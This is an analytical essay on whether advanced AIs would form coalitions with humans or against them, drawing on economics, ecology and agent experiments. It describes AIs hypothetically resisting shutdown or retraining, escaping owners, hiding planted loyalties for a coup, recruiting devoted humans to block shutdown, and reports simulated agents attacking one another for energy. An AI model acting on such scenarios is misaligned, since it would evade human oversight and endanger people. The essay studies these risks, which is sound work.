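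Another participant objected that misaligned AIs could obey the law while they gathered power and trust, then break it once nobody could punish them. Barnett's answer depends on whether AIs learn to conspire before or after the handover, and nobody has a good way to predict that. Hundreds of agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face while humans still held all legal authority, although these agents shared a developer and a task.

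### What ties an AI to a human group

A developer can train a model to serve its customers, its government or the developer itself. Even imperfect training can influence alliances. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a personal AI. If the goals of Alice's AI are closer to Alice's than to those of Bob's AI, she and her AI are natural partners against Bob and his. Both AIs could have somewhat odd goals and still have no reason to join forces.

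The objection is that present training methods may stop working on AIs that understand their own situation and act independently. Alice's AI might then seem loyal to her but be no closer to her than to Bob.

Ownership of the hardware can tie an AI to a group even if the AI has no loyalty to it. An AI that runs only in one country's data centers will stop running if an enemy destroys them, so it has a reason to defend them. The tie is weaker if copies also run elsewhere. But the owner can also switch the machines off, which gives the AI a reason to escape, so dependence on a group's hardware could also push AIs towards a human-AI divide.

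An AI without legal personhood also needs someone to sign its leases and answer for it in court. An AI that had fled to North Korea would need protection from foreign police and courts as well. It would have a stake in its protector's survival as long as it had no other protector.

### Money from one group, labour from another

Humans and AIs may also stay together because each has something the other lacks. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray made a similar argument in 2008 to explain why poor people so often fight beside the rich of their own ethnic group instead of beside the poor of other groups. War requires both money and labour. The poor can supply labour but can hardly spare money, while the rich have money but usually gain too much from peace to start a class war. An ethnic group with rich and poor members can supply both the money and the labour.

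In their model, people can fight over either of two public budgets. The class budget pays for things that favour the rich or the poor, such as universities or primary schools. The ethnic budget pays for things that favour one ethnic group, such as its religious festivals. An alliance that fields a share σ of all the fighters wins that share of the budget, but someone has to pay the fighters.

A group that bears all of its alliance's costs chooses to spend an amount worth σ(1 − σ) of the budget, as long as its costs are small compared with its income. This leaves it with σ − σ(1 − σ) = σ². A group that pays nothing keeps σ, and a group that pays a fraction λ of the costs is left with λσ² + (1 − λ)σ.

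Suppose that peace gives each side half of either budget, that 70% of people are poor, and that a rich person earns five times as much as a poor one. These figures are roughly right for India in the 2000s. Giving up money hurts the poor more, so on one of Esteban and Ray's assumptions about how much more, the poor would field only about 51% of the fighters in a class war. They would also bear all their own costs, leaving them with 0.51² = 0.26 of the class budget, about half their peacetime share.

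If an ethnic majority makes up 85% of the population and has the same mix of rich and poor as the minority, it would field 85% of the fighters in an ethnic war. Its poor members would be left with between 0.72 and 0.85 of the ethnic budget, depending on how much of the cost they paid. They would therefore do better in an ethnic war than in a class war or at peace.

In this model, owners resemble the rich because they have chips, electricity and legal title, while AIs resemble the poor because they can supply vast amounts of skilled labour. In a war of all AIs against all humans, each side would start with only part of what it needed. Two rival coalitions of owners and AIs would each start with both resources and labour, so they should find it easier to fight.

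The comparison fails because the poor are weak for a reason that doesn't apply to AIs. They struggle to pay for a war because they need their money for food and rent. An AI needs neither, and a misaligned one might put everything it controlled into the fight. The model also assumes that the rich can keep their money safe until they choose to spend it. But AIs that run banks and data centers already operate the property their owners would contribute to the war, and might seize it on the first day. Legal title would offer the owners little protection if the courts had stopped working.

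Unlike the poor in the model, an obedient AI works without wages or a share of the winnings, so its owner can use its labour without bargaining, which favours mixed coalitions. An AI with its own goals needs a reason to stay in the coalition, and that reason may weaken if the humans' contribution shrinks.

The choice of enemy also depends on how much each prize matters. If the poor and the ethnic majority are each 80% of the population, and the poor bear half the burden of an ethnic war, they would prefer an ethnic war to a class war if the ethnic budget were worth about 65% as much as the class budget. A smaller ethnic budget may also be enough, because this figure assumes that the poor would field 80% of the fighters in a class war, which is generous to their side. For AIs, the class budget roughly corresponds to freedom from shutdown and retraining, and the ethnic budget to whatever their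 coalition with humans hopes to win. An AI that cares a lot about avoiding retraining and nothing about a shipping lane would choose a conflict between AIs and humans, even if a mixed coalition were easier to arm.

Esteban and Ray also found that the rich may fund an ethnic war even when they prefer peace, because they fear a class war more. Owners who distrusted their AIs might likewise offer them a stake in beating a foreign rival. This would work only if the AIs wanted something that victory could provide.

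### Rival states

States have the most power over AIs because they can control territory, power stations and courts. They can also put different model families on the same side. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If American forces came to depend on all four companies, their models would all be working for the United States, while Chinese forces could rely on other model families.

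Such a war could start without misaligned AIs. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* describes a war game about very rapid AI progress in 2027, in which the host took part. The United States and China went to war in the game even though its AIs were relatively benign. Such a game mainly shows what its players expect of governments, so it is weak evidence about what governments would do. But the players easily found reasons for war that did not come from the AIs. Barnett also allows that AI could make war more likely by speeding up the invention of powerful weapons.

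A war in which obedient AIs serve both governments only partly fits Barnett's forecast. Each side contains humans and AIs, but the dispute is between the humans, and the AIs have no say in it. States would have more trouble with an AI that could gain by deserting. War might make desertion harder, because both governments would cut the links through which their AIs could communicate across the front. But it would also make governments less willing to switch off an AI they suspected of disloyalty, since the enemy's AIs would still be running.

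### A few people with loyal AIs

Ordinary rivalry between companies is unlikely to lead to war while states can enforce the law against all of them. The larger danger is that a few people inside one company could control enough AIs to overpower everyone else. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are best placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize power over a state.

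Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. AIs that replaced them and obeyed a single person would remove this restraint. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if AIs could do the strikers' work. People plotting a coup would not have to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

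The AIs' loyalty could be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of the research staff with obedient AIs could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next models, which would then build it into their successors. The armed forces might buy systems descended from these models without knowing whom they served. Testing might not reveal the loyalty, especially if the company was far ahead of the people checking its work. Researchers have already built demonstration models with a trained behaviour that stays hidden until a particular signal appears, although concealing a plan through years of military use would be much harder.

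Fearon's argument about keeping coalitions small helps explain why such a coup would be attractive. Soldiers and ministers who help a usurper expect rewards, and may turn on a usurper who withholds them. A usurper who relied on obedient AIs could keep almost everything, because the AIs would expect no reward.

The conflict would be between one group of humans and all the others, though people in the streets might see robots fighting humans and conclude that AIs had turned against humanity. If the AIs are loyal to a human leader, capturing or persuading that leader could end the fighting. If they have only pretended to be loyal, the leader may be their first victim.

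A coup by humans and a takeover by misaligned AIs might be impossible to tell apart beforehand, since they would follow much the same steps. Developers can guard against both by checking their AIs for hidden loyalties, monitoring what the AIs do, and stopping insiders from tampering with training.

Rivalry between companies gives some protection against planted loyalties. A loyalty planted at one company passes to that company's later models but not to a competitor's, so the competitor's AIs could help look for it. This protection is weaker if one company is far ahead, and it fails if a government merges all the leading companies into a single project and puts one person in charge.

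### Whether a model family would hold together

If a model family has customers on both sides of a war, each copy might serve whoever operates it, all the copies might serve the developer, or the copies might help one another against everyone else.

One of Barnett's critics thought it plausible that AIs within one company would share goals, because most of them would probably be branches of a single large training run. Related models also sometimes favour each other's answers. Another argument suggests that misaligned models from different companies could have more in common than one would expect, if the companies used similar training methods. When training fails, it may produce goals that are simpler or quicker to pursue than the intended ones but usually lead to the same behaviour in training. Similar methods would then tend to produce the same substitutes, rather than random goals, even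 in separate training runs.

Models from the same family can diverge after their first training run. In 2024, researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese army described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama, an openly available model from Meta. That November, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use Llama. Rival armies can therefore use models from the same family, and each army can train its own copies further, give them different instructions and keep them on separate networks.

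A company that keeps its weights private has more control over the model family. It can retrain every copy or cut off a customer. But the company must obey the laws of the country where it operates, and in a war its government would probably order it to stop serving the enemy. The state would then have put the family on one side, regardless of what the copies had in common.

Copies could cooperate across a front only if they could communicate or predict each other's choices. Some engineers argue that good design would prevent this. An AI could receive each request in a fixed format, answer it, and lose all memory of it, without learning who had sent it or whether anyone was watching. Such an AI would have trouble joining a conspiracy, and equal trouble becoming loyal to the navy or bank that uses it. But an agent that plans a naval campaign needs to remember what it has done and exchange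 messages with others, so at least some military AIs would probably not work this way.

### AIs partly aligned with humanity

AIs might also divide by how much they care about humans. Thane Ruthenis doubts that humans could rely on any such division, and argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that rival AIs would find it easier to bargain with one another than with people. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans.)

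Ruthenis imagines a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe, so the tribe offers to help one of them against the other. But the nations talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and they understand each other better. One of them hints to the other about the tribe's offer, hoping to gain an advantage in a separate negotiation. The rival guesses what is going on and makes a better offer, and the two nations agree to cheat the tribe without needing to like each other.

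A reader objected that the premise of wholly misaligned AIs was unlikely. The reader argued that partly aligned AIs would naturally unite around human welfare, which they would all value to some extent. Misaligned AIs might then form an opposing coalition because they would have no other allies.

Suppose two AIs each give human welfare 40% of the weight in their goals and the other 60% to a private project that doesn't harm people. If one of them takes control of the world, it fully achieves its goals and scores 1, while the other still scores 0.4. If a wholly misaligned AI takes control and ruins human life, both score 0. Each partly aligned AI would therefore prefer the other to the misaligned AI, and humans would prefer either of them. Two misaligned AIs with unrelated goals have no such reason to prefer each other.

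The result holds only if the private projects leave enough resources for people. If each project needed all the world's farmland, the winner might have to choose between its project and human welfare, and the loser could be left with nothing. The AIs must also be able to identify each other. A misaligned AI would claim to be partly aligned if that got it into the stronger coalition. Ruthenis points out that people who could reliably check an AI's values would not need to play AIs off against each other, because they could build an aligned one. AIs might be better at checking each other, but humans would then have to trust their reports.

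The reader compared the two coalitions with the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The Allies had democracy in common, while Germany and Japan were partners only by necessity and would probably have fought each other if they had won. But the Soviet Union, which fought on the Allied side for most of the war, was not a democracy. A common enemy seems to have held the Allies together at least as much as common values did, and the West and the Soviet Union came into conflict soon after their victory.

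A related dispute is whether AIs would see humans as a special threat. One participant argued that an AI with random goals would see humans as just another party with different goals, and so as a possible ally. The opposing argument was that AIs share an interest in not being switched off by humans. That interest would matter less if AIs gained the power to switch each other off, because an AI's most dangerous enemy could then be another AI.

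The same reader also disputed the colonial example, pointing out that colonial powers fought each other constantly and that indigenous peoples took different sides. In the Pequot War of 1636–1638, for instance, Mohegans and Narragansetts fought beside English colonists against the Pequots. The reader added that the Cherokees fared much better than the Pequots or the Susquehannocks, probably in part because of which colonists they allied with. Ruthenis asked in reply how often colonised peoples had ended up better off. Mixed coalitions were common, as the reader said, but having colonial allies did not save most indigenous peoples from losing their land.

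### Humans who would take the AIs' side

Even a war that began between humans and AIs would probably have some humans on the AIs' side. Some might share the AIs' goals, as people have joined foreign armies for a cause. Others might care little about those goals but love a particular AI. An AI that had known someone since childhood, and had become a friend, adviser or lover, could have great influence over them. A few such people could be valuable to a rogue AI if they controlled access to a data center, because a shutdown procedure that needs a human's approval fails if the human refuses.

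People can support rights for AIs without wanting AIs to win a war. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and will share human social and moral concepts. He is therefore happy to bring them into the legal system, under the same laws as humans, and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who did not share his exact values. Humans already disagree about issues such as the legal status of AIs, and this proposal would put Barnett at odds with supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

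Some AI rights campaigners count AIs among their colleagues. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights with a chatbot called Maya. The group does not claim that every AI is conscious, but wants protection for any that might be. A chatbot's role in such a group is poor evidence of how the underlying model would act elsewhere, since another user could ask the same model to write against AI rights.

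In 2025, Adele Lopez described online communities that had formed around chatbots with mystical personas, many of them running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users posted prompts meant to awaken similar personas in other people's chatbots, and some published manifestos for AI rights. Lopez worked largely from public posts, which don't show what these people would risk for an AI. The personas could also have spread without the model planning it, because a chatbot that adapts to what a lonely or mystically inclined user enjoys could lead to the same posts.

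The replacement of GPT-4o was also a small test of whether people would try to save an AI. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some described the change as the loss of a friend. The protesters were loyal to one model, and many of them complained bitterly about GPT-5.

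## Competition between AI systems for compute

AIs might also turn on one another because they need the same things. Charles Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that the struggle for existence is usually most severe between members of the same species, because they live in the same places and eat the same food. A fox competes with other foxes for rabbits, but hardly at all with cows. By the same reasoning, an AI's fiercest competitors would be other AIs, since they all run on chips, electricity and data centers, while humans mostly need food, water and land.

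Ecologists use the term niche overlap for the degree to which two populations depend on the same limited resources. A simple way to measure it is to compare the share of its budget that each population spends on each resource, then add up the smaller shares. Suppose two model families each spend 70% on chips, 25% on electricity and 5% on land and water. Their overlap is 1, the highest possible. If humans spend nothing on chips, 10% on electricity and 50% on land and water, mostly to grow food, their overlap with either family is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Overlap leads to competition only when the resource is scarce, which is why foxes and cows don't compete for the air they both breathe.

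### The Lotka-Volterra equations

The standard model of two competing populations is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the populations, and r₁ and r₂ their growth rates when nothing is scarce. The carrying capacities K₁ and K₂ are the sizes at which each would stop growing if it were alone. Then:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

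The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one more member of population 2 slows the growth of population 1, relative to one more member of population 1 itself. A value of 0 means population 2 has no effect on population 1, and a value of 1 means an additional member of either population slows population 1's growth equally.

If both carrying capacities are 100 and both coefficients are 0.5, growth stops when N + 0.5N = 100, which leaves each population at about 67. If the coefficients are 1.1, the populations could in theory balance at about 48 each, but the slightest lead upsets the balance. With 50 members in population 1 and 45 in population 2, the first can still grow a little, because 50 + 1.1 × 45 = 99.5, but the second can't, because 45 + 1.1 × 50 = 100. The first then grows to 100 while the second dies out. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause saw something similar when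 he grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, on the same food.

If two identical populations only use the same resources, however, the coefficient is 1. It rises above 1 only if each harms the other more than it harms itself, for instance by sabotaging its rival's data centers. Using a coefficient of 1.1 between AI lineages would therefore mean assuming some hostility from the start. At exactly 1, a small advantage is still enough for one population to eventually displace the other without attacking it.

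A coefficient can also be negative. Humans currently build the chips and power stations that AIs run on, so more human workers allow more AIs to run. If humans and AIs each had a coefficient of −0.5 and a carrying capacity of 100, both would grow to 200.

### What would count as a population of AIs

Researchers have begun to apply ecological models to AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from such models. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) draws on ecology to examine when humans and AIs can live together, though it denies that AI is literally another species.

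One could treat all the running instances of a model family as a population of AIs. Because copies are so easy to add, the compute they use is a better measure of the population's size than the number of instances. The population's carrying capacity is then the compute it would use without rivals, given the available chips, power and paying customers.

An AI model spreads when somebody decides to run more copies of it, unlike animals, which breed when they are well fed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will make that decision at first, and so choose which lineages grow. An AI that could copy itself would have to choose between using compute for copies and using it for other things, a choice that most evolutionary models leave out. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes simulated programs that face this choice because they run, interact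 and replicate on a single energy budget.

Carrying capacity is also far from constant. While builders add chips as fast as either family could use them, both can grow, and a small lead does not harm the family that is behind. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) sets out conditions under which human and AI populations both grow without limit. Unlike the extinction of a species, the exclusion of an AI can be reversed, because a company can store a model's weights cheaply and run them again years later.

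Finally, AIs can bargain. Two lineages could divide up data centers or customers instead of fighting over them. They might also reduce their overlap by specialising. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes an auction experiment in which bidding agents with different objectives settled into different niches, especially when they had more resources.

Taken literally, the ecological argument predicts that rivalry will be worst between models in the same family. A new model usually does the same work as its predecessor for the same customers, often on the same machines. If the two have different goals, the older one has reason to act before its replacement arrives, even if it is unlikely to succeed, and a failed attempt would warn humans. If both want the same state of the world, the older one has no such reason, so needing the same resources makes AIs rivals only if they care who gets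 them.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known evolutionary argument about AI. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, thinks AIs will meet all three because companies will use many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

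He then argues that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so its owner may do better. An AI is also harder to switch off once a company has built it into its daily operations. Careful developers cannot prevent this alone, since their AIs may lose customers to less scrupulous ones.

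Hendrycks's argument is mainly about competition among AIs, which he warns could leave them in perpetual conflict. But he also expects them to favour one another over humans. Animals often help relatives, who tend to carry the same genes, and he points out that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs.

One of his own examples counts against this step, because male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, although those cubs resemble them far more than any gazelle does. Natural selection favours helping relatives that are more similar than the average competitor. It could therefore make an AI favour its own lineage, but that would give the AI no reason to spare a rival lineage.

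Hendrycks also argues that once humans contribute nothing, selection between groups will favour all-AI groups because they will outperform mixed ones. This could drive humans out of groups while leaving the groups in competition with each other. His example is chimpanzees, which cooperate within a troop and attack other troops. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulations in which selfish strategies took over when agents interacted in groups of 64. In groups of four, cooperative strategies remained common in two of the three games, probably because groups consisting only of cooperators did so well. If this holds more widely, selection favours loyalty to a small team more than loyalty to AIs in general.

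*The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions but argues that these are too weak to support the conclusion. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates, but human breeders have often selected for obedience. Customers could do the same with AIs, even in a ruthless market. Companies also copy ideas from competitors and redesign models in large leaps, so AI lineages are more tangled than those of animals, and selection shapes them less. The paper agrees with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

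Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a response to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than the paper suggests. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) includes a note asking any AI that reads it not to make itself evolve. The note warns that evolving replicators compete for resources and that nobody knows whether their niche would overlap with ours.

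*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that falls between the two scenarios. The researchers gave 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives from its operator. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts.

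Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell to 10% in the second, where the surviving agents wrote little and so did little reasoning. In eight of the second market's ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in ten runs in which the researchers removed agents at random.

One lineage therefore displaced the others without any rivalry between agents. The agents did not know that they were in a market or could go bankrupt, and no agent's income depended on what another did. They competed only for the 20 places. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled which agents reproduced, as a breeder would, and still got agents that were bad at their job. This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce traits nobody wanted, but the agents in the experiment had no chance to be selfish towards humans.

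### Why rivals might take from humans first

The strongest reason to doubt the ecological argument is that humans own the compute. Suppose that two AI lineages control 30 units of compute each, humans control the other 40, and any fight destroys a fifth of the compute at stake. If the lineages fight each other for their 60 units with equal chances, each can expect to end up with 24, down from 30. If they seize the humans' share together and the fight destroys a fifth of all 100 units, each ends up with 40. But if humans control only 10 units and each lineage has 45, the same joint attack leaves each lineage with 40, which is less than it started with.

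How much compute an AI loses to human control depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants only to do its assigned work can already use the chips it runs on for that purpose. An AI that wants to prove theorems loses every chip used to answer customers' questions, no matter who made the model running on it. Human ownership of chips therefore gives AIs a common target only if their goals differ from their assigned work.

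Hanson expects AIs to respect human property because seizing it could lead them to seize property from one another. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* counters that property rights tend to break down when someone else could use the property much more efficiently. For example, farmers took land from nomads by force, and English landowners enclosed common land. AIs would gain less by robbing one another than by robbing humans, because they would all use the resources about equally well.

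The reply needs some adjustment, because a thief's gain depends on the land's value to the thief, not to the owner. If an acre is worth 100 to any AI and 1 to a human, an AI gains 100 by taking it from either. But another AI would spend up to 100 to defend it, while a human would spend at most 1. Humans are therefore easier to rob, but they are also easier to buy out. An AI could offer 2 for the acre and avoid a war, unless the owner needed the land to live on and refused to sell.

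Such refusals would become more likely as AIs spread. Data centers used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025). But *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) points out that they already compete with people for water and energy, and with plants for land, as in Virginia, where they have replaced cornfields. In the earlier example, if solar farms raised land and water from 5% to 30% of the AIs' spending and chips fell to 45%, the AIs' overlap with humans would rise from 0.15 to 0.40.

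The blog post *The Limits to AIs* concludes that AIs, as the more efficient species, would displace humans just by competing for energy and minerals. In ecology, though, two species can often coexist if different resources limit them, and chips might limit AIs long before farmland does. The economics writer Noah Smith expects humans to keep well-paid jobs as long as the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that Smith makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned freely into computing. It might then be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

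In Mohseni's model, much depends on whether AIs still need humans. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive, so that humans would be as well off as before with a quarter of them, and a quarter is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce with all the resources and no humans. If humans receive a share x, the AI keeps 1 − x and gains from working with them only if 1 − x > θ. Humans gain only if x > 0.25, so both can gain if θ < 0.75. When θ reaches 1, an AI that cares nothing for humans has no reason to leave them a quarter, unless they could destroy more than a quarter of its output. Rival AIs might bid up the price of human help, but only while they still needed it.

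Competitors can also agree to increase the supply of compute before they divide it. If two lineages with 50 units each invest 10 apiece in chip factories and power stations, and the total grows to 200, each ends up with 100. Fighting over the original supply would have given each an expected 40. Growth thus gives AIs a reason to avoid fighting each other, though it may harm humans if the new power stations take up farmland.

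### Shortages of chips and power

Developers compete for compute. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the contest between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as a race to produce the most tokens per watt per dollar, in which brand and safety reputation are secondary. This is overstated, since customers will also pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but each of these companies can sell more with more chips.

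The main limit on AI computing may be shifting from chips to electricity. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) reports an estimate by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov that AI systems in the United States generate about 125 tokens per person per day, while the electricity supply could support about 44,500. Installed hardware was therefore the limit at 2024 levels of infrastructure. The three project that power will become the limit by 2028. However, power can be short locally even when the national supply is sufficient. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power.

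Rival AI companies have traded compute even when it was scarce. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, although its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Google could have kept the chips for Gemini but chose to earn money by supplying them to a competitor.

Humans made all of these decisions. There is no sign that Gemini tried to keep the chips or that Claude tried to get them. *Why AIs aren't power-seeking yet* suggests a reason. When the best models could manage only tasks that take a person about two hours, gathering resources first was rarely worth the time. On a two-year project, by contrast, three days spent breaking into other computers would take 0.4% of the time and could speed up the rest.

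Models have since made some progress towards handling longer projects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. An agent that sought extra compute would probably choose poorly guarded machines, which would bring it into conflict with their human owners and any AIs using them.

### Experiments with scarce resources

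In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed AI agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill one another and take the victim's energy. Agents died when their energy ran out, but the researchers had not told them to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no way to gather more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

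The published figures fit six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83.3% attack rate means it attacked in five of six. When the prompt called the situation a game, it attacked in only one of six. If the wording made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The results are grouped by model, which suggests that both agents in a trial ran the same one. If so, GPT-4o was killing its own copies, which is hard to reconcile with loyalty to a model family. But no humans took part, so the trials could not test whether the agents would rather rob a human than another AI.

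In an experiment by Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three or four agents that could not communicate repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource when only one or two units were available. Requests exceeded supply 72.5% of the time with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. If each agent had decided at random, with a suitably chosen probability of making a request, requests would have exceeded supply only 26% to 31% of the time.

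Mori and Johnson's explanation is that models that reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice at the same moment. Similarity may therefore help copies join a revolt, where all must do the same thing, but make it harder for them to share a resource, where they must take turns.

Mori and Johnson call the result tribalism, but their "tribes" are three styles of play, which they found by sorting the agents statistically. The agents did not know who the others were and could not have formed alliances. Staying out of a crowded round also scored as highly as getting a unit in an uncrowded one, so the game rewarded predicting the crowd more than obtaining the resource.

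A follow-up paper, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), used seven agents running small models from three families. Each agent had an adjustable tendency to follow or oppose its model's forecast of demand. In one version, agents with similar tendencies formed groups, usually two groups of three and one agent alone. One model from the OPT family regularly joined the group with the Pythia models instead of the other OPT model. However, Johnson had written the grouping rule and given that model a starting tendency on the same side of the midpoint as the Pythia models, so the result is weak evidence against AIs dividing by family.

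When the resource had room for only one agent, the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the most successful type of agent won 84.2% of the time. Only 8.5% of rounds were not overloaded, so these agents must have won at least three quarters of all rounds by staying out while others overloaded the resource. Groups reduced overload when the resource was very scarce, because it was rarer for all seven agents to try to use it at once.

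*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation that comes closer to a choice between humans and AIs. Its agents are short of resources and can share them fairly, transfer some to one another, or exploit the supply in a way that harms humans. If they could also take the same amount from a rival AI at the same risk, their choices would show whether they preferred to take from humans or from AIs.

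## Uploads, augmented humans and human-AI teams

An AI that preferred robbing humans to robbing other AIs would have to tell them apart. This is easy today because humans and AIs differ in several ways at once. Humans have biological bodies, human parents, legal personhood and broadly human values, and nobody can copy them. AIs lack the first three, and anyone with the weights can copy them, though it is less clear whether they have human values. New technology could create beings with some features of each group. For example, an upload, a hypothetical software emulation of a particular human brain, would have that person's memories but be as easy to copy as an AI.

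The table compares four less typical cases with an ordinary human and a present-day AI model.

| | Biological body | Human ancestry | Human values | Legal personhood | Possible to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person with a brain implant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who delegates most decisions to an AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the AI may not act on them | Yes | Only the AI |
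| Upload | No | As a copy of a human | At first | Unsettled | Yes |
| AI trained to imitate one person | No | No | Imitates them | No | Yes |
| Present-day AI model | No | No | Disputed | No | Yes |

People with implants already exist, and they have the same features as anyone else. Someone who lets an AI manage their savings, messages and votes is also plainly human, though the AI may decide which side their money supports. Such people might also face the penalty for being labeled AI that was seen in the bargaining experiment.

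An upload and an AI trained to imitate the same person would be hard to tell apart in conversation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent one. An emulation would reproduce the causes of the person's behaviour, so it would either remember the event or report that it didn't. If humans accepted uploads as their own, a hostile AI could pose as an upload. Humans would then need a mark it couldn't fake, such as a signed record of the brain scan.

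Legislators could change who counts as a legal person without changing anyone's body or mind. Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses letting AI agents own themselves and make contracts. If the law gave these rights to all digital minds, legal personhood would no longer separate humans from AIs. If only uploads received them, they would have a legal privilege to defend against other AIs.

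### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody is close to uploading a human. Scientists would have to record how a brain's neurons behave, map their connections and run a model that combines the two. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has recorded every individual signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Mapping is further along. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times as many.

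In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. The brain model is based on a map of about 140,000 real neurons, but the map shows only which neurons connect and how often. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the threshold of each one.

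Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes several limits of the simulation. The brain model steers the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The simulated visual system hardly affects what the fly does, and the simulation largely leaves out learning, hormones and hunger.

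Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team trained a network based on a worm's neural connections to control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. If a network based on a worm can move a fly's legs, a lifelike video of a fly walking is poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written with help from an AI model, notes that no complete map of a mouse brain exists yet. It estimates that even superintelligent AI would probably need about a year to produce the first human upload,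 partly because chemical preparation and animal trials take time.

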